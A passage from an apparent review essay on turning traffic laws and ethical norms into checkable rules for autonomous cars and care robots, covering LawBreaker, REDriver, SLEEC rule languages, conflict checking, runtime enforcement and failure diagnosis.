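| Margin | 8 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The lowest margin is −3, so the robustness score is −3 and the car broke the rule. A car that peaked at 28 km/h would score +2, meaning it obeyed the rule but came closer to breaking it than a car that scored +15. A pass-or-fail result would not show that difference.

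The score can be misleading when a rule mixes units. The full rule, "always, if it is foggy, speed below 30", means that at every moment either there is no fog or the speed is below 30. The score for an "either/or" is the higher of the two margins. Sun and colleagues measure fog on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.5 or more counts as foggy and the fog is at 0.6, the margin for "no fog" is −0.1. At 33 km/h the speed margin is −3, so the score is −0.1. At 80 km/h the score would still be −0.1. The software detects both breaches, but the score does not show how serious each one is.

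### Searching for trouble

LawBreaker uses the score to look for situations in which a driving system breaks the law. The search works as follows:

1. The software lists the different ways of breaking each law. At a yellow light, for example, a car can fail to stop before the line, or fail to move on after reaching it.
2. It generates 20 random scenarios by varying the vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, time of day and weather.
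3. It runs the driving system through each scenario and scores the traces.
4. For each way of breaking the law that it has not yet found, it keeps the scenario that came closest.
5. It combines and alters the scenarios it has kept, and runs the new ones.
6. It repeats this for 20 generations, making 420 runs in all, or stops earlier if it has found every kind of breach.

Under the simple speed rule, a scenario in which the car peaks at 24 km/h scores +6. If the search moves a slow lorry out of the way and the car reaches 28 km/h, the score falls to +2 and the search keeps the change. Another change may then take the car over the 30 km/h limit. In practice, the software scores the negation of the law and tries to raise that score, which is equivalent to lowering the original one.

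Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Of the 24 Chinese traffic rules they checked, version 6.0 broke 14 and version 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. The car also had an accident in 173 of the scenarios. Apollo hesitated at a yellow light until it crossed on red, drove fast in heavy rain or fog, and misjudged its distance from a turning bus while overtaking. The team attributes the newer version's worse record to its use of deep learning for decisions, which made it drive more aggressively.

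The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so poor perception did not cause these breaches. The simulator itself may have caused some of them. One of the 14 rules requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog, but the simulated car did not support fog lights, so Apollo could not have complied.

Guiding the search by the score helped only moderately. Across three test situations and both versions of Apollo, LawBreaker found on average about 23 of the 82 possible kinds of breach per session. Random scenarios revealed about 20, so many of the breaches were evidently easy to find.

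Newer tools search faster. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that different laws often concern the same place. A car approaching a stop line may break the yellow-light rule or the red-light rule depending only on when the light changes, so a scenario useful for testing one rule is also useful for testing the other. Their tool, SLaFE, groups such rules and searches for breaches of them together. It produced all ten kinds of breach it looked for, in 5.1 minutes each on average. The best earlier tool produced nine and took 9 minutes, and the others produced at most three.

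SLaFE's tests also used Apollo in LGSVL, so there is still little evidence about other driving systems. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that LawBreaker's outdated interface ties it to Apollo 6.0. Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) thought a similar search tool was promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives that they cannot freely change.

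### Correcting the plan while driving

LawBreaker finds breaches before a car goes on the road, and *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formulas to prevent breaches during the drive. REDriver is an enforcer placed between Apollo's planner and its controller. It builds a trace of the next few seconds from the planned trajectory and the planner's predictions about traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. If the trace's robustness score is at or below a chosen threshold, REDriver changes the plan before it reaches the controller.

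In the published example, the stop line is 44 metres ahead and Apollo predicts that the light will be red in 8 seconds. By then, the plan would take the car 0.75 metres over the line. REDriver repairs the plan in three steps:

1. It finds the first moment at which the score falls below the threshold, which is 10 in this example. After 6 seconds, the car would be 8.15 metres from the line. The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so the score is 6.15.
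2. It calculates how much a small change in each quantity would raise the score. This is the gradient, which here shows that moving the car further from the line would help most.
3. It moves the planned position at 6 seconds back by 7.7 metres, which raises the score at that moment to 13.85.

REDriver does not change the rest of the plan, so the planned position at 8 seconds is still beyond the line. To follow the repaired plan exactly, the car would have to cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds, far more than its planned speeds allow. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for how speed and position depend on each other, because doing so would mean rebuilding the planner. In practice, Apollo keeps making new plans and REDriver keeps making small corrections to them.

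They replayed scenarios in which LawBreaker had made Apollo break the law, and ran each 100 times. The table shows how many runs at three kinds of junction complied with the traffic-light rule.

| Junction | Apollo 7.0 alone | With REDriver, best threshold | With REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

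The results depend strongly on the threshold. If it is too low, REDriver sometimes reacts too late. Many lawful plans score exactly 1, so a threshold of 1 or more makes REDriver alter plans that need no repair. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans REDriver changed from 4–8% to 17–52%. The best results use thresholds chosen on the same scenarios used for testing, so they are probably optimistic. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often made Apollo issue an emergency stop, which overrides any plan.

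REDriver took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which is fast enough for a layer that checks trajectories. It raised compliance above 50% for seven of the 14 rules that Apollo had broken. Sun and colleagues blame missing simulator features for the results on the other seven, which include the rule about driving slowly in fog or heavy rain.

REDriver's largest weakness is that it relies on the planner's own predictions. In the published example, it uses Apollo's prediction that a pedestrian near the junction will stand still. If the pedestrian steps out instead, REDriver has checked the plan against the wrong future, and it has no independent prediction to compare. It also assumes that the sensor data is accurate. A higher threshold allows some room for error, but the score has no fixed unit, so that room can't be expressed in metres or seconds. RSS avoids part of this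 problem because it assumes the worst reasonable braking by the car in front instead of predicting what that car will do.

*ProbGuard* (2025) keeps LawBreaker's traffic laws but decides whether to intervene based on the estimated probability of a future breach. REDriver's designers later called its repairs opaque and described enforcement during the drive as a last resort (*FIXDRIVE*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025).

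### What "safe" turns into

Translating a law into a formula can change what it requires. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows vehicles to pass on a green light, but the LawBreaker formula requires the car to be moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way. Apollo therefore breaks the formula by waiting too long at a green light, which the quoted article does not forbid.

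At the two junctions where REDriver helped most, Apollo had broken the formula because it was too cautious to go on green, and REDriver made it go. The cars got through faster, and hesitation at a junction can itself cause problems, but the improvement is not evidence that REDriver stopped dangerous driving there.

Formulas also need numbers that the law does not supply. Sun and colleagues explain the yellow-light rule as meaning that a car at a safe distance from the line should stop. Their formula applies this to any car up to 3.5 metres short of the line, whatever its speed. At 40 km/h, a car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs nearly 8 metres to stop, so one 3 metres from the line could obey the formula, if at all, only by stopping inside the junction.

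They are open about choosing these numbers, and users can change them. Of 60 relevant Chinese rules, they could write 57 as formulas but test only 24, mostly because the simulator lacked features such as railway tracks. The three they left out included a duty to obey ferry staff, which they considered too vague. Some of the 57 are vague too. One tells drivers at a flashing yellow light to "pass after confirming safety", and the team had to decide what counts as confirmation.

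RSS makes the same kind of choice explicitly. It starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The formula replaces "reasonable" with a response time and limits on acceleration and braking. Engineers can test a car against those numbers, and a regulator can debate them. But no fixed set of numbers covers everything a court might consider, especially in an unforeseen situation.

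Some translations of traffic rules into formulas keep almost none of the original content. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a planner with a rulebook of 25 rules. Its rule about yielding to others checks only how close they are and how fast they are moving. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the software never counts as broken, so perfect compliance with them doesn't show that the planner signals or chooses lanes correctly.

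Checking a trace at separate moments can also miss events between those moments. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second and might clip a corner in that time. *MakSafe* (2026) criticises many earlier formalisations for ignoring the space that vehicles occupy as they move.

Even a correctly detected breach may be excusable. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates parts of the UK Highway Code into logic and separates whether a driver broke a rule from whether the driver deserves a penalty. A car that edged over a stop line to let an ambulance through would get a negative robustness score, just as it would if its driver were impatient. A rulebook can allow for the ambulance only if someone has already ranked making way for it above stopping at the line.

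### Language models as readers of the law

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and somebody has to revise them when the law changes or the car enters another country. Liu and colleagues criticise LawBreaker on these grounds, and their own tool uses language models to turn traffic laws into descriptions of possible breaches. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to work out what the law requires of a car in a given situation.

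They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and built a catalogue of 227 labels for road features and conditions, such as a T-junction or roadworks. The model selects the labels each provision depends on. In a given driving situation, the software retrieves the provisions whose labels all match, and the model lists what the car must and must not do.

Jian and colleagues compared the results with requirements that people had derived by hand for 896 combinations of labels. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared words, the model scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative methods. This is a large improvement, but many differences from the hand-derived requirements remain. Shared words are also a weak test of legal meaning, because leaving out "not" reverses a rule but barely changes the score.

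They also installed a monitor based on this method in 20 driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic in 15 scenarios. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to those with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. Because the scenarios were designed to provoke breaches, these figures do not measure how often the cars would break the law in ordinary traffic.

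Jian and colleagues suspect that many driving systems represent a pedestrian or an ambulance as a physical object to avoid, without recording that it has priority. If so, a validator that relies on the same representation would lack the information to enforce priority rules. Their monitor only reports breaches, but they want future systems that act on the rules to have a way to permit temporary breaches when safety justifies them, which is the problem rulebooks address.

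Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles will guide how the government authorises and monitors automated vehicles. Its principles include complying with traffic rules, behaving predictably around others and protecting vulnerable road users, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology industry association that supports the draft. A developer who wants to test in simulation whether a car behaves predictably will still have to decide what to measure.

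## Ethical rules written with exceptions, from 2022

Testers of driving systems could start from traffic law. For a robot that helps people get dressed, there are only general principles, such as privacy and autonomy, which someone must turn into instructions for particular situations. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for doing this in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They call the results SLEEC rules because the underlying norms are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. The rules follow the basic pattern "when X then Y, unless Z".

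### From autonomy to a pair of curtains

Their example is a dressing robot in the user's home. It has cameras, a touch screen, voice recognition and a link to the home's lights and curtains, and the user wears a smart watch. The procedure has five stages:

1. Choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local customs.
2. Replace each principle with something more concrete, match that to what the robot can detect and do, and write a simple rule.
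3. Look for ways in which obeying the rule could harm someone or offend another principle.
4. Where two principles pull in opposite directions, decide which matters more in this setting and write an exception clause.
5. Label the rule, record which principles it helps and harms, and return to stage 3 until nobody raises a new concern.

The group interprets autonomy, for instance, as consent and the power to give instructions. Because the robot can recognise speech, this leads to a simple rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This could expose someone who is undressed, so the group adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But refusing may upset the user, so under a second exception the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

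Townsend and colleagues record the last exception as good for autonomy and psychological health and bad for privacy. This exception is disputable because the robot would expose an undressed person when they may be least able to judge whether they want that. The robot could switch off the lights first, and the group notes that open curtains would not reduce the user's privacy at night with the lights off. A different group might well have settled on a different rule.

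It therefore matters who takes part. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists, community leaders and members of the public to write the rules together with the developers. Engineers are needed because a robot cannot follow a rule about distress if it cannot detect distress. Townsend's group does not expect discussion to settle everything, and accepts that it may reveal deeper disagreements than people had supposed. They argue that an open process makes the rules legitimate even for those who would have chosen differently. The paper is a proof of concept and offers no evidence about whether two separate panels would arrive at similar rules.

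Townsend and colleagues say they cannot be sure of finding every exception, and they advise stopping when another round of the procedure no longer adds confidence.

### A conflict worked by hand

People who add rules and exceptions one at a time can easily write two rules that no robot could obey together. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) built SLEECVAL, a tool that looks for such pairs before anybody installs the rules.

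SLEECVAL translates each rule into a process, a formal description of the events that may happen next and when. It writes these processes in tock-CSP, a language that treats the passage of time as an event called a "tock". Here, each tock marks one second. The checker then runs two processes side by side, and an event that both rules mention can happen only if both allow it. The rules conflict if the pair can reach a state in which nothing more can happen, not even a tock.

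Two early rules for the dressing robot failed this check:

- Rule A: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them within 3 seconds.
- Rule B: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains and is undressed, it does not open them.

If the user is dressed, only rule A applies and there is no problem. If the user is undressed, the check goes as follows.

| Seconds since the request | Rule A | Rule B | What can happen next |
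|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The curtains must open within 3 seconds | The curtains must stay closed | A tock |
| 1 | 2 seconds left | The curtains must stay closed | A tock |
| 2 | 1 second left | The curtains must stay closed | A tock |
| 3 | The curtains must open now | The curtains must stay closed | Nothing |

After three seconds, rule A requires the curtains to open before any more time passes, but rule B forbids opening them. The tool reports the sequence that led to this conflict: a request, an undressed user and three tocks. People must then decide which rule should take priority. Townsend and colleagues' version of the curtain rule resolves the conflict by making "undressed" an exception to the instruction instead of a separate rule.

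SLEECVAL also checks for redundant rules. If one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the rule without a deadline adds nothing. In the first version of the dressing robot's nine rules, the tool found four conflicting pairs and two redundant ones. It also found one conflict and seven redundancies among seven rules for a firefighting drone. Checking each set took about a minute or less on a laptop.

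Some conflicts depend on timing and are much harder to spot by reading. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the drone. One rule requires it to go home within a minute if its battery is critically low and the temperature is below 25°C. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after it has sounded its alarm, because its operators may be near the landing place and should not have a drone fly towards them with its alarm blaring. Each rule is sensible, and usually the drone can obey both. The checker found a case in which the battery runs low, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and 47 seconds after that the drone reaches its one-minute deadline for going home while the five-minute ban still applies.

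The same method can check a design for the robot's control software against a rule. In a simple model of the drone's software, the checker found that the drone could sound its alarm and fly home a second later, which breaks the five-minute rule. Engineers can correct this fault in the planned behaviour before any validator has to intervene.

However, the checks compare events by name, so they find a conflict only when two rules restrict the same event. If one rule calls for "open the door" and another for "close the door", the checker does not detect a conflict. De Sanctis and colleagues deal with this in their care robot by adding an explicit statement that it must never have to do both at once, but someone has to identify every such pair.

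### Explaining a conflict to a lawyer

Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried SLEECVAL. They found the rule language intuitive. When two rules clashed, however, the tool showed only a sequence of events, and they wanted clearer messages. Much of the later work has tried to make these messages clearer.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) checks rules with a logic solver instead of the step-by-step processes. For the curtain rules, an engineer could use the solver to look for a history of events in which an undressed user makes the request and the robot obeys both rules. No such history exists, and the solver's proof of this shows which parts of the rules are responsible. The tool turns the proof into a diagnosis, or proves that the rules have none of the problems it checks for. The paper's case studies include 39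 rules for a system already in use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) puts the method into an editor that highlights the cause of a problem in the text of the rules.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) combines language models with automated reasoning to help people write and check rules. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu use a language model to explain a model checker's counterexamples in ordinary language. This is sensible because the model checker still determines whether there is a conflict. However, a fluent but mistaken explanation could lead a lawyer to change the wrong rule.

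### Two readings of "unless"

These tools can help only if the people who write a rule and the software that applies it understand "unless" the same way. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" only suggests that the robot keeps them closed when the user is undressed. A speaker could add "and if she is undressed, it depends how upset she is" without contradicting themselves, so the rule needs an "in which case" to state what happens then.

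They translate a rule with two exceptions into three statements. Here C₀ is the condition that starts the rule, C₁ and C₂ are the conditions of the exceptions, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ are the matching obligations:

- If C₀ is true and C₁ is false, do O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, do O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true, do O₂.

The exceptions are nested, so C₂ matters only if C₁ is also true. In the curtains example, the robot considers the user's distress only if the user is undressed.

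In the 2025 version of the York language, Getir Yaman and colleagues instead evaluate the exceptions from last to first. The first true one they find determines the response, whether or not the exceptions listed before it are true. The curtain rule, the example on which the field was built, gives the same result on both readings because its last exception restores the original instruction.

Two readings of a rule for the firefighting drone give different results. When its camera starts recording, the drone sounds an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it goes home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Suppose nobody is nearby and it is 40°C. On the York reading, the temperature exception applies and the drone does not have to do anything. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone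 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with nested exceptions. In that version, the software checks the temperature only if a person is nearby, so the drone sounds its alarm.

Both readings are legitimate. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that writers could bracket the clauses another way, and the York language lets writers group exceptions with curly brackets. But a nurse who approves the English sentence cannot tell which reading the robot will follow.

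### Rules around a working robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes the full path from norms to a finished system: people find the relevant norms, turn them into precise requirements and check them, and engineers then build the system and verify it before release. De Sanctis and colleagues observe that most research on SLEEC rules stops before the building. Their own system, SLEEC@run.time, applies the rules while a robot is working. The robot in their scenario helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals, and has nine rules. Three components surround it:

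- The monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and translates them into the conditions that the rules mention. A reading of 26°C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
- The enforcer passes the conditions to a model of the rules and receives the obligations that follow.
- The executor translates an obligation, such as "alert the nurse", into tasks that the robot's own software carries out.

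The rule model is a separate file of if-then statements that runs on its own server, so an administrator can replace it while the robot is working. This works best for rules that rearrange existing conditions and responses. A new rule about a patient's breathing, for example, would also need code in the monitor to recognise breathing.

Fixed limits like 26°C make the robot's behaviour change abruptly, and conditions such as "highly distressed" have no obvious limit. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. A room at 25°C might then count as somewhat too warm. This would make the change more gradual, but somebody would still have to decide how true "too warm" is at each temperature.

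De Sanctis and colleagues describe the enforcer's task with a map of the situations the robot can be in, which they call its ethics state space. It has three regions:

| Region | When the robot is in it |
|---|---|
| Ethics-respectful | No rule applies |
| Ethics-critical | At least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the respectful region by carrying out its obligations |
| Ethics-disregarding | The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot get back, because it has no rules, its rules leave something out, or it does not do what they require |

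The enforcer is meant to move the robot from the critical region back to the respectful one. A situation counts as critical whenever a rule covers it, even if it is only an ordinary pause between two exercises. The software can only check whether a rule applies, so it classifies any situation the rules overlook as respectful. The definition therefore has to assume that the set of rules is complete.

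### The patient who finished every repetition

The rule that De Sanctis and colleagues use as their main example, S2, covers training sessions. In slightly simpler words:

> When the patient is not exercising, wait a minute and then show the next exercise,
> unless they did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
> unless they have already been encouraged, in which case ask on the screen how they want to continue,
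> unless they have physical problems from the exercises, in which case tell them the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

With nested exceptions, a patient with a physical problem gets a nurse only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and has already had encouragement. Someone reading the rule quickly would probably expect the physical problem alone to be enough. The table compares the nested reading with the York reading for a patient who has stopped exercising.

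| Repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Nested reading, as in SLEEC@run.time | York reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All done | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Too few | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Too few | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Too few | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Suspend, alert nurse |
| All done | No | Yes | **Next exercise** | Suspend, alert nurse |
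| Too few | No | Yes | **Encourage** | Suspend, alert nurse |
| All done | Yes | No | Next exercise | **Ask the patient** |

A patient who completes all ten knee bends but hurts a knee on the last one gets a minute's rest and then another exercise. A patient who stops after six because of pain is encouraged to continue.

The York reading handles both of these patients better, but it has a fault in the last row. If the software still has the encouragement on record, a patient who needed encouragement and then finished properly has to answer a question on the screen instead of moving on. The rule mixes two kinds of exception. Encouraging the patient and then asking what they want are successive steps, which suit nested exceptions, while an injury matters at every step.

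Giving physical problems their own rule, and applying S2 only to patients without them, would repair the nested version better than changing the order. If the physical problem came first, the robot would encourage only patients who had one.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to keep the robot's response proportionate. They argue that encouraging the patient first avoids needless interruptions and helps to distinguish a lack of motivation from a real physical problem. They acknowledge that the rule does not deal with severe problems, which they assign to the robot's ordinary mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules.

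This is reasonable for a collapse, which should not have to wait for an ethics module. It is less convincing for a strained knee, which may not be severe enough to trigger the mission logic but is a good reason not to start another exercise. The division could also create a clash, because the robot puts the enforcer's tasks ahead of those it had already planned. If the mission logic has planned to end the session and S2 calls for the next exercise, the ethical rule might override the safer plan.

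### 750 correct answers

De Sanctis and colleagues ran the test program on a small wheeled robot and the monitor, enforcer and executor on a workstation, connected by Wi-Fi. Together the three components added an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and never more than 104. To test larger rule sets, they generated 110 artificial ones with 10 to 60 rules each and up to 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. About half of the sets took less than 300 milliseconds, including some with around 300 clauses. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses in total, so speed is unlikely to limit such systems soon.

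They also showed S2 working on ARI, a humanoid robot. The prototype did not yet support time limits, so it could not apply the rule's one-minute rest.

The evidence on whether the nine rules are good comes from interviews with four experts. De Sanctis and colleagues revised the rules between interviews, and the last expert suggested only minor changes. One expert's comments led to a new rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of tiredness during an exercise, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. All four experts, however, were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules. The interviews did not include any patients, nurses or physiotherapists, although Townsend and colleagues' procedure calls for involving users and health workers.

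The system passed all 750 random test cases, and De Sanctis and colleagues conclude from this that it is effective at enforcing ethical principles "defined as SLEEC rules". The expected answers came from the same nine rules, read in the same nested way, so the tests check only whether the system follows that reading. For example, if a patient has completed every repetition and has a physical problem, the expected answer is to show the next exercise, and the enforcer passes by doing so.

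Another of the nine rules, S1, is an even clearer example. It covers the start of a training session for a patient who cares about privacy, so the robot normally closes the door. If the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether the door may stay open. Under a last exception, "unless permission was not asked", it should do nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked, and otherwise does nothing. The "not" is probably a slip in the published table, and the software may well contain the intended version. But a test that takes its expected answers from the rule would give a perfect score with or without the "not".

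Such a test can still catch mistakes in translating nested rules into software. To test the rules themselves, someone, perhaps a physiotherapist, would have to go through a list of situations and decide what the robot should do in each without looking at the rules.

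## From a failed simulation to a changed rule

Suppose a physiotherapist watches a simulated session in which the exercise robot moves a patient with a hurt knee on to the next exercise, and objects. Somebody then has to find out why it happened and change the rules without spoiling the cases they already handle well. The work runs in a loop:

1. Record the failed run, including the sensor data, the perception software's description of the scene, the planner's proposals and the validator's verdicts.
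2. Find the moment when the run went wrong, which is often several seconds before any harm.
3. Decide which part of the system was at fault.
4. Change the rule, if the rule was at fault.
5. Rerun the failed scenario.
6. Rerun all earlier scenarios, to check that the change has not broken anything.
7. Get the approval of a person who is responsible for the rules.
8. Release the new version and keep recording.

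*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) reduces the loop to two formulas:

new rules = old rules ∪ repairs

new tests = old tests ∪ failed cases

The second formula is sound practice, because a failure that has happened once is worth checking for in every later version. The first is riskier because its repairs are new or stricter rules, while fixing a needless veto usually means loosening or deleting a rule. A team that only adds rules will end up with a robot that is safe but too restricted to do its job.

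### Which part was at fault

The same bad outcome can have quite different causes, and a simulator lets engineers separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Fault | Example | Check in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | The software labels a visitor in a long coat a coat stand | Give the validator the true scene and rerun |
| Wrong prediction | The planner expects a pedestrian to stand still, but she steps out | Give it her actual movements and rerun |
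| Missing rule | No rule keeps Pac-Man off a power pellet when a ghost is beside it | List the rules that applied at the moment of failure |
| Wrong threshold or exception | The yellow-light rule covers only the last 3.5 metres before the line | Change the number or remove the exception |
| Wrong priority | A car crawls behind a cyclist because a solid line outranks any delay | Swap the two rules |
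| Intervention too late | The validator orders braking when the car can no longer stop | Let it act a second earlier under the same rules |

Changing the rules works when a rule is missing, a number is wrong or the rules are badly ranked. It works poorly for a perception fault. If a robot mistakes a visitor for a coat stand, a rule to slow down near coat stands would let it pass the rerun, but it still wouldn't recognise the visitor. If the planner keeps proposing bad actions, developers can retrain it instead, though this leaves no changed rule for anyone to read and approve. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *From Failures to Fixes*, selecting scenarios that resemble a driving system's failures and training the system further on them.

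Researchers have written little about diagnosing failures, though they have written a lot about finding them. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of publications and found only 15 studies that met their criteria. They explain that diagnosis is hard because each module may run thousands of times in one scenario, and every output affects what the sensors measure next, so a small early error can surface much later in a different module.

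One precaution is to evaluate each module only on the information it had. *MoDitector* (2025) checks a planned trajectory against the objects the perception software detected, not the objects actually present, so that a failure to detect a pedestrian is not counted as a planning error.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated more of the search. In its main example, a simulated car stops in a roundabout for no visible reason. The software replays the run, changing the scene but not the car's settings. When it removes a red truck ahead, the car drives on, so the truck triggered the stop. The software then compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently. It puts the truck back and tries new settings in that module only, which saves a lot of time because a system like Apollo has over 1,100 settings. Raising the speed limit changes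 nothing, but raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lets the car through.

The car's vision model had given the truck a score of about 0.2 for "brake", probably because it looked a little like a red light. The threshold is a misconfiguration in Feng and colleagues' terms, but their method looks for faulty settings, so it would identify a setting even if the vision model were at fault. With the threshold at 0.5, the car would also drive past a real red light that the model scored at 0.3. Someone would have to rerun the red-light scenarios before accepting the repair, and the results might show that the vision model needs fixing and the threshold was fine.

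### A robot in front of a fire exit

This case and its numbers are invented. A hospital robot's validator vetoes any move that would bring it too close to a person too fast, and the fallback after a veto is to stop. In one simulated delivery, visitors fill the corridor. The validator vetoes the next move, so the robot stops directly in front of a fire exit for 90 seconds.

The record shows that perception had identified both the visitors and the exit. The prediction that the visitors would stay put was correct, and so was the veto. The failure occurred because the validator checks what the planner proposes, but no rule requires a check of the fallback.

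The team first tries to fix the failure by adding a prohibition, "Do not go within 3 metres of a fire exit." The failed scenario now passes. But when the team reruns its full set of 200 simulated deliveries, the robot will not drive past fire exits even in empty corridors. About a third of the routes pass a fire exit.

The second repair keeps the prohibitions unchanged and adds an exception to the fallback: "After a veto, stop, unless the robot is within 2 metres of a fire exit, in which case back away from the exit first."

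| Rules | Runs in which the robot blocks an exit | Runs with a needless veto |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 |
| First repair | 0 | 74 |
| Second repair | 1 | 10 |

A team that counted only violations would choose the first repair. The second is better on almost any view of what the robot is for, but it still fails in one case, when a patient in a wheelchair has stopped behind the robot and it cannot reverse. The hospital's fire officer would need to decide whether that is acceptable, and might approve the change if a trapped robot calls a nurse at once.

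### Principles from judged cases

The idea of building rules from cases predates the simulators. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives an ethical principle from dilemmas that ethicists have judged. Each case compares two actions by how well they fulfil a list of duties, and the principle specifies when one action is preferable to another. According to Dennis and Fisher, people wrote the scenarios by hand.

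Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. The program starts with a principle so general that it approves every choice, and tightens it until it no longer approves the wrong ones:

1. The driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicists say to leave her in control. The program concludes that an action is preferable if it does not sacrifice the driver's autonomy.
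2. The driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicists say to take control, which the principle gets wrong. The program adds an alternative, so that an action is also preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better.
3. The driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. The ethicists say to leave him in control. The principle already gives that answer and stays the same.
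4. A bale of hay lies ahead, and hard braking would make the car behind crash into the driver, who has started to brake. The ethicists say to take control. The program adds preventing a collision as another alternative, and it limits the clause about autonomy so that autonomy no longer wins when the danger to people is great.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or score the existing features on a finer scale. This is probably the most useful part of the design, because it forces people to state a difference they had only felt.

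After six cases, the principle has five alternative conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough to rank one action above another. One condition is only that the action keeps the car in its lane better. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, taking control meets that condition. Leaving the driver in control meets another, because it would prevent harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against somebody's life, so the program had no basis for connecting the two. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

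Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions testing the program's principles for four areas, including medication reminders and search and rescue. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time; excluding that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program. The result is decent evidence that ethicists agree with one another about such cases, but weaker evidence about new ones.

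### Each failure as a constraint

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) analyses mathematically, uses software to find the next case, whereas GenEth relies on a person to think of it. A learner proposes a candidate that fits every example so far. A checker, called an oracle in the literature, then looks for a case in which the candidate fails. That case becomes a constraint on the next candidate, and the loop ends when the checker finds no more failures.

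In the earlier fire exit example, now with invented numbers, the rule is "do not stop within *d* metres of the exit", and the learner has to find *d*.

- It proposes 1 metre. The simulator finds a robot parked 1.2 metres away that blocks a wheelchair, so *d* must be more than 1.2.
- It proposes 3 metres. An engineer points to a stop at 2.1 metres that was harmless, so *d* can be at most 2.1.
- It proposes 1.8 metres. The simulator finds a robot 2.4 metres away that blocks a hospital bed, so *d* must be more than 2.4.

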